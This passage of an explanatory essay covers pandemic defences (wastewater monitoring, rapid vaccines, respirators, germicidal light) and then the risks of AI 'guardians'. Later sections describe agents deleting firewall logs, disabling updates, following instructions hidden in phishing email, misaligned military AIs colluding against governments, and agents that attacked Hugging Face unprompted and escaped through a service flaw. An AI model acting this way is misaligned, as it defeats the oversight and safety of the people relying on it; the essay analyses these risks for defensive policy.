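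Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could monitor wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, or about $3 million each. Even $1 billion is small compared with the cost of a pandemic, and a basic network at airports around the world might cost only tens of millions. He expected these costs to fall quickly, as the price of sequencing had.

False alarms are a problem here too, because unfamiliar sequences constantly turn up in sewage. AI may reduce the number of false alarms, but officials will still have to decide whether to disrupt millions of lives before anybody is visibly ill.

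### Vaccines in 100 days

Regulators approved the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Design took very little of that time. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days and gave the first dose to a volunteer about nine weeks later. Esvelt estimates that designing a vaccine of this kind takes under 24 hours, so even an AI that designed one instantly would save no more than a day or two.

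The rest of vaccine development takes longer, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The body needs a couple of weeks to respond to a vaccine dose. To show that a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers have caught the disease. AI can help researchers choose trial sites and help factories reduce waste, but the factories and trained staff must already exist.

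Preparation before an outbreak saves much more time. When Sudan virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, broke out in Uganda in 2022, experimental vaccines took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were no new cases to test them on. When it broke out again in January 2025, researchers had doses ready and began a trial four days after the government declared the outbreak. In Rwanda in 2024, vaccination against the Marburg virus began within about ten days.

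This is progress towards the 100 Days Mission, but starting a trial is far from having an approved vaccine, and in each case scientists already knew the virus. The best preparation for an unfamiliar virus is to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole virus families in advance. AI is most useful for this work because it can search for designs over years instead of days. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for American investment in AI for vaccines, treatments, disease surveillance and diagnosis.

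Political decisions can undo such preparation. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest vaccines to design and manufacture.

Even complete success might come too late for the fastest-spreading viruses. Esvelt notes that the Omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of scientists sequencing it in November 2021. American regulators authorised a booster adapted to Omicron more than nine months after it was sequenced.

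A vaccine in 100 days would still be worth having. Using modelling, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that Covid vaccines would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths if they had arrived that quickly. Lockdowns and other precautions had slowed the virus enough for an earlier vaccine to reach people in time. Vaccines against a deliberate attack would also depend on other measures to slow the spread before they arrived.

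### Protection that works against any pathogen

A good mask or clean-air system works even when no one knows which virus is spreading. It can be in place before the attack, so it avoids the delay that can make a vaccine arrive too late.

Esvelt wants governments to stockpile comfortable, reusable respirators with battery-powered fans for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare. He estimates that these workers make up about 10 percent of the American population, or some 34 million people. At $300 per respirator, equipping them all would cost about $10 billion. No respirator met all his requirements in 2022, but he thought one could be developed without a fundamental advance. Workers would also have to trust the respirators enough to go to work during a deadly pandemic.

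For everyone else, Esvelt favours better ventilation and germicidal lamps. Ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres kills viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates human skin or eyes. He reports that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 percent of the germs in air or on surfaces. An American safety body limits skin exposure to 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 millijoule a minute, so each 90 percent reduction would take one or two minutes. That rate would help a lot in a classroom where people breathe the same air all morning, but much less when two people talk face to face. Esvelt thinks higher levels are probably safe and wants more studies to confirm it.

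Trials in occupied buildings have had less impressive results than these figures. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested an older kind of ultraviolet air disinfection in Australian care homes. Their main comparison, published in 2025, showed no significant fall in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis showed about 12 percent fewer. In the earlier model, a 12 percent cut in transmission would reduce growth over 100 days from 20,000-fold to about 1,500-fold, which would be very valuable but would not stop the outbreak.

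No single measure works against every pathogen. RAND researchers considered a "fast" pathogen that spreads rapidly, a "silent" one that spreads widely before symptoms appear, and a "saturating" one that grows in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. Masks would help against the fast pathogen if people put them on in time. The silent one would spread before anyone thought to wear a mask, so clean air and sewage monitoring matter more. Masks would not protect crops from the saturating one, and people might need sealed safe zones.

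AI has little to do with most physical defences against an outbreak. It may help engineers design a better filter, but people still have to manufacture millions of respirators and install germicidal lamps in schools. A country could easily spend a lot on AI for biodefence while neglecting the measures that would slow an outbreak most.

### Why researchers think offence is favoured

Bengio and colleagues cite a RAND study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, as finding that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the study's five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker.

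Speed is the most convincing of the four. A contagious pathogen spreads exponentially, while vaccines need trials, approval, factories and delivery.

Cost also favours the attacker. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. But a fair comparison would subtract the money that defences save even if no attack occurs. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017. If cleaner air prevented even 5 percent of that, it would save $15 billion a year.

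Attackers can also choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and they need only one. This is a strong argument against relying on a separate vaccine for each pathogen, but a much weaker one against relying on clean air and respirators, which work on many pathogens at once.

The fourth asymmetry, that attackers can fail and try again while defenders must stop every attack, is overstated. A failed attempt can expose the attacker, and an outbreak that health workers contain at 500 cases is terrible but far from a global catastrophe.

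Defenders' one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and scientific knowledge. Aveggio and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads expertise. The laboratory trial suggests that it had not shrunk much by mid-2025, but AI advice has improved since then, which supports their concern.

The conclusion that the attacker has the advantage is sound for a contagious virus and a society that relies mainly on vaccines. But counting four asymmetries against one does not measure the size of that advantage, which would be smaller in a society with clean indoor air and stockpiled respirators. The advantage also does not make an attack likely.

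### Few attackers and many obstacles

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see major obstacles for beginners, who have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Past attacks support these experts' view. Aum Shinrikyo had money, years to prepare and a virologist with graduate training, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that an expert at an Army laboratory had sent them. War on the Rocks warns that the American government is losing its specialists on biological weapons, which makes it easier to ignore this kind of historical and technical knowledge.

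Few people want mass death, and a pandemic would be useless for most political aims because it would kill the attacker's own supporters too. Esvelt considers pandemic weapons strategically worthless to states. The danger comes from the small number of people he calls zealots, who want to cause a pandemic rather than threaten one. Threats of punishment hardly deter them.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how many people have the skills. Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest methods for assembling a virus. If one person in a million wants mass death, regardless of skill, the expected number of people with both the skills and the intent is 0.03, so there is probably no such person. If AI helped 3 million people follow these methods, the expected number would be three. Assuming that skill and intent are independent is optimistic, because someone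 who wants mass death may study biology for that purpose.

A skilled attacker would still need a suitable virus. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that scientists knew of no credible candidate for starting a new pandemic, and his strategy begins by trying to keep it that way. To delay attackers, he proposes a treaty against experiments that identify such viruses, liability for researchers whose work leads to catastrophe, and universal DNA screening. The delay would give governments time to build the monitoring network and install the protective equipment. In a 2023 follow-up, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues keep the emphasis on trusted protective equipment, germicidal light and ventilation, alongside rapid medical research.

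The plan could plausibly shift the balance towards defence, because its main protections don't depend on guessing which virus an attacker will use. Its weakness is that replacing the air systems in a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take many years, while AI advice on laboratory work improved noticeably in little more than a year.

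## Guardians that fail, collude or exceed their authority

AI guardians are riskier than protective equipment such as respirators. A broken respirator harms only its wearer, and an attacker can't give it instructions to work against them. AI guardians need access to networks and private records, and sometimes the power to shut other systems down, so a guardian that makes a mistake or obeys the wrong instructions can do a lot of damage.

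### Guardians that share a flaw

Guardians that share a flaw can fail on the same case, which is called correlated failure. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI guardian with a 1 percent chance of failing badly in any year. On average, one guardian fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million, so there is almost always another hospital that can take patients. If all the guardians run on the same model and fail together, the average is still one failure a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once.

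The hospitals could buy guardians from different companies, but research from 2025 suggests that this helps less than hoped. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, across many language models, when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company were especially alike, but the most accurate models tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so a guardian might be too lenient towards an offending model similar to itself.

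The likely reason is that companies train their models with much the same text and methods. These studies mostly used test questions, so they don't show how often two guardians would miss the same attack. The trend is still bad for defenders, who want the most capable guardians they can get.

A buyer can check whether two guardians share blind spots by testing both on the same planted attacks. If they mostly miss the same ones, the money for the second would be better spent on a different kind of protection, such as a fixed limit on outgoing data.

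### Losses that monitoring can't reverse

Bank regulators have worried about shared exposures for a long time, because a bank can absorb one bad loan more easily than a thousand that go bad together. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper gives only their own views. They adapt a standard formula for loan losses to a single agent:

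expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the harm spreads. If one in 10,000 of an agent's payments is harmful, and a harmful payment takes $500 from each of 20 accounts, the expected harm is $1 per payment. A defensive AI that detects the error within minutes can get most of the money back, so detection and response work well against ordinary losses of this kind.

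Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and response can't do the same for irreversible harm, and that adding more agents doesn't dilute the risk if they all share a model. In their account of monitoring over time, the chance of an irreversible disaster depends only on its hazard rate, meaning how often such disasters strike. A simple version shows what this implies. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

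1 − e^(−λ*T*)

A 1 percent chance each year amounts to about a 39 percent chance over 50 years, however good the monitoring is. Halving the annual chance, for example by denying agents the ability to take the dangerous action, lowers the 50-year chance to 22 percent.

The proof assumes that a review can't intercept an irreversible action before it happens. It also assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, which amounts to assuming that monitoring and intervention don't affect how often irreversible actions occur. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the important question is whether they hold for a particular guardian. Anthropic's auto mode checks a command before the agent runs it, which breaks the first assumption whenever it blocks an irreversible action. But it let through 17 percent of the dangerous actions in real work, so the assumption is still roughly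 right for a disaster that needs only one such action to get through. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that fitting the model to real data remains the central open problem.

Some of the paper's other results are useful even to a reader who doubts its assumptions. If an attacker's total effort is fixed, better detection shifts more of it towards irreversible attacks. Detection also becomes less effective as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep improving it. Removing a dangerous ability gives more lasting protection, since an agent with no way to send money can't send it to a thief, however persuasive the thief's AI becomes.

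Nagaraj and Lee want to limit how many institutions depend on any single model, and they don't expect the institutions to do enough by themselves. A bank bears the whole cost of its prevention efforts, while much of the benefit goes to other banks.

### Outages that defenders cause

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems, although nobody had attacked them. The software ran deep inside Windows so that it could stop intruders, which is also why one bad file could keep a computer from starting. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

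The causes of the outages in November 2026 are less clear. Within a week, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

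The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed one of the outages, at the NSA, to patching. He called upgrades to old systems necessary but told Americans to expect more outages as companies and agencies carry them out, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). The former security officials in DiMolfetta (2026), *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. AI contributes indirectly, by finding the flaws that people then hurry to fix.

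Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a company protects a million computers and sends each update to 1 percent of them two hours before the rest. A bad update then crashes 10,000 computers instead of a million. When the update is good, the other 990,000 computers wait two more hours for protection, which is usually an acceptable delay when mass attacks take days to appear. The choice is harder if attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update addresses.

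Having an AI agent do the patching would save time but add new ways to fail. Joint guidance on agents, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical agent with permission to change files on every company device. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the evidence an investigator would need. In another example, an agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require a restart.

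Guardians also have to read hostile material, which can contain instructions meant for them. An attacker could hide a command in a phishing email so that the agent screening the email downloads malware. The guidance recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, keeping logs where agents can't change them, and making sure people can undo an agent's actions. These ordinary precautions would have helped in both examples.

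### Guardians that side with each other

A misaligned guardian would be worse than a careless or gullible one, because it would have its own reasons to let an attack succeed. The blog Planned Obsolescence accepts that people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, but calls the result "extremely precarious". If the American and Chinese militaries both come to depend on AI systems, developers will probably have trained those systems in broadly similar ways, and that training could have rewarded them for undermining human control. If both systems turn out severely misaligned, they may do better by cooperating against the two governments than by fighting each other on the governments' behalf. They wouldn't need to share a goal, only to agree on how to divide what they win.

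Suppose each system values continued obedience at 10 and total control at 100. If they rebel together and share control equally, each gets 50 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so rebelling has a higher expected value than obeying when *p* is above 20 percent. If people promise 30 to whichever system reports the other, that threshold rises to 60 percent. People can therefore discourage collusion by rewarding informers as well as by making a takeover less likely to succeed. But the systems would have to believe the promise, and a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may not care about the reward.

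The argument holds only if both systems are badly misaligned, find a way to communicate, and trust each other to keep a bargain that no court will enforce. However, AI systems have colluded in experiments, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in attacking Hugging Face although nobody had told them to.

One reply is to divide power among several guardians, as constitutions do so that a country doesn't have to depend on a virtuous ruler. Several companies would separately build guardians of similar ability, each guardian would watch the others, and any drastic action would need a majority. A takeover would then require most of the guardians to go bad, hide it from the rest and stay coordinated until the plan was complete.

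How much this helps depends on how independent the guardians are. If five guardians each have a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and the causes are separate, the chance that three or more are misaligned is 0.9 percent. If half of each guardian's risk instead comes from a flaw in training methods that all five companies use, the chance of a misaligned majority rises to about 5 percent, even though each guardian's own risk is still 10 percent. The findings on shared errors make the second case look more realistic, although they concern wrong answers on tests, which are very different from bad aims.

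Separately built systems might also develop similar aims without sharing a flaw, since staying in operation and gaining influence help with almost any goal. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the guardians disagree. If a person decides, the most persuasive guardian may win even if it is wrong. If the guardians can shut each other down, one may shut down another first because it expects to be shut down itself.

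Separate guardians are still worth having, because they should catch many ordinary mistakes and any single system that misbehaves. The joint guidance recommends something similar on a small scale, with several agents approving moderately important actions and a person also approving the most important ones.

### Whose permission does a guardian need?

A police officer's powers come from the law. In most democracies, officers need legal grounds to stop someone and usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. Someone who thinks an officer has broken the rules can complain to an oversight body or go to court. These procedures often disappoint the people who use them, but they exist and apply to an identifiable officer.

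An AI guardian on its owner's network needs much less authority. Companies can already let software block their connections or delete their files, and Nvidia's platform for controlling agents relies on this kind of authority. One part, OpenShell, denies an agent all access by default and grants only what the declared task requires. According to Nvidia, it enforces these rules outside the agent's process, so nothing the model writes can change them. The other part, Sentry, runs separately on a chip and watches for agents that try to exceed their limits. Nvidia promises to quarantine such agents almost instantly, according to *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026).

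An Nvidia executive said its security platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had been using it early on, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). That's plausible, because OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after seeing several warnings, and an automatic quarantine wouldn't have depended on their decision. But the agents escaped through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use. OpenShell's permissions might not have stopped that, and Sentry would have had to detect it. Nvidia also sells the chips that this monitoring needs. And if hundreds of companies adopt the platform, they will share any flaw in it.

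Britain's planned Cyber Shield would cover far more networks. In sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, "red" agents would probe for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended against attacks as they happened. Each organisation would control the agents on its own systems, according to The Record. This limit is important because the NCSC, the cyber agency designing the shield, is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

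Some of the plan would still affect outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists automatic nationwide blocking of malicious websites and networks among the plan's six requirements. If the system blocked a small shop's website by mistake, the shop could quickly lose customers, so it would need a fast way to appeal. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair doesn't, and the NCSC has given no timetable.

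The NCSC also helped write the joint guidance, which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Defending a power station does not meet either condition. The shield is compatible with the guidance if it is delayed until the technology improves, but an agency that expects attacks at machine speed will feel some pressure to start early.

#### Entering other people's computers

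A White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), set up a programme in August that lets approved American companies spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' computer systems. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security oversee the programme, and companies need written approval for each operation. The officials can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to an armed attack. If a company finds it has entered an American's computer, it must stop and report it. The government can also require a company to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

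The law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that the memorandum does not authorise private "hack back", in which a victim breaks into an attacker's computers on its own initiative.

| | Police | AI guardian on its owner's network | Company in the US programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The law, and often a judge | The owner | Two federal officials, in writing, and a judge where the law requires one |
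| Main limit | Grounds for suspicion, territory | The owner's property and general law | Foreign criminal groups, no lethal or warlike operations |
| Where a wronged outsider can go | A complaints body or a court | The owner, or a court if the owner broke the law | Unclear; the memorandum creates no enforceable rights |

The last row shows the programme's biggest weakness. Criminals often work from other people's computers, so an operation against a ransomware gang could wreck the server of an innocent business abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks who would be liable for that, how sure officials must be of a target, and whether the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches binds the companies. The memorandum left many such details to procedures that the two officials had 60 days to write.

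It doesn't mention AI agents either. Approval covers an operation, so an agent might take thousands of steps within one without anyone reviewing them. The programme would also fit hunter/killer AI poorly, because a rogue AI that nobody directs isn't obviously a "foreign group".

*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) sensibly proposes that governments decide in advance which narrow, reversible steps a company may take at once on systems it controls, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access. Public authorities would take over when containing the attack required more than that, and entering another country's systems would always need government authorisation. The proposal doesn't help much if the attack comes from a country that won't cooperate and authorisation takes a week.

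Any of these arrangements needs reliable records, because nobody can judge a complaint without knowing what the guardian did. The joint guidance warns that such records are hard to keep when several agents contribute to a decision, and that an intruder who steals a trusted agent's identity will leave logs that look legitimate. It asks organisations to name a person responsible for errors. That person should have enough time and information to catch some of those errors.

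### Surveillance and dependence on one company

Police have never been able to watch everyone, mainly because they couldn't pay enough officers. AI could remove that limit. If the computing needed to read one person's messages for a day cost one cent, a government could read the messages of 50 million people for $500,000 a day. It might start by looking for someone planning a biological attack, which few people would object to. But it could use the same system to find the organisers of a protest the next day just by changing the system's instructions.

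Drones raise the same problem in the physical world. Planned Obsolescence suggests that if intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, people might need AI surveillance and drone police to keep assassination under control. These measures would make people safer from assassins but more vulnerable to whoever commanded the police drones.

One company might come to control an AI that no other system can check. The leading AI developers are now within a few months of each other, but if AI speeds up research tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which people have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", with police and armies dependent on an AI that might be loyal to its maker's chief executive. The company could reach this position without threatening anyone, by keeping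 its best model for itself.

Keeping several companies about equally capable would prevent this, but close competition leaves each less time to make its systems safe. Outside inspectors could check whom a model has been trained to obey, but they would need access that companies have only begun to grant and better tests for hidden loyalties than now exist.

### Defence without a central guardian

Vitalik Buterin thinks decentralised defence can avoid much of this danger. He calls his approach d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, and the *d* also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anybody power over them, such as secure software, clean indoor air and tools that help people judge information for themselves. If ordinary people and towns are hard to attack, they have less need for a powerful protector.

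This is target hardening applied to a whole society. Car immobilisers stop thieves without identifying them, and air filters protect people without recording who they are. Such defences need no warrant because they don't search anyone, and nobody can use them against a protest.

Some defences don't work well when decentralised. Somebody has to make DNA screening compulsory, and many small organisations would be safer leaving their patching to a large provider, even though that concentrates power. Decentralised defence also doesn't protect against an AI that has already gained a decisive lead, which is why Buterin wants the defences built before then.

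Part of the industry makes a similar case for open AI models. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia and partners including CrowdStrike and Hugging Face formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) reported that the alliance's members see open-weight models as a way to prevent concentrated power and strengthen collective defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* adds that many defenders can inspect and improve open tools. Hugging Face had good reason to agree, because it had needed an open model when commercial ones refused to help.

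Attackers can also download open models and study them for weaknesses for as long as they like. Open models also spread ownership of defensive AI more than they spread the risk of failure. If a thousand towns each ran their own defensive AI, independent of the national government and technology companies, but had all downloaded the same model, one trick could still get past all of them.
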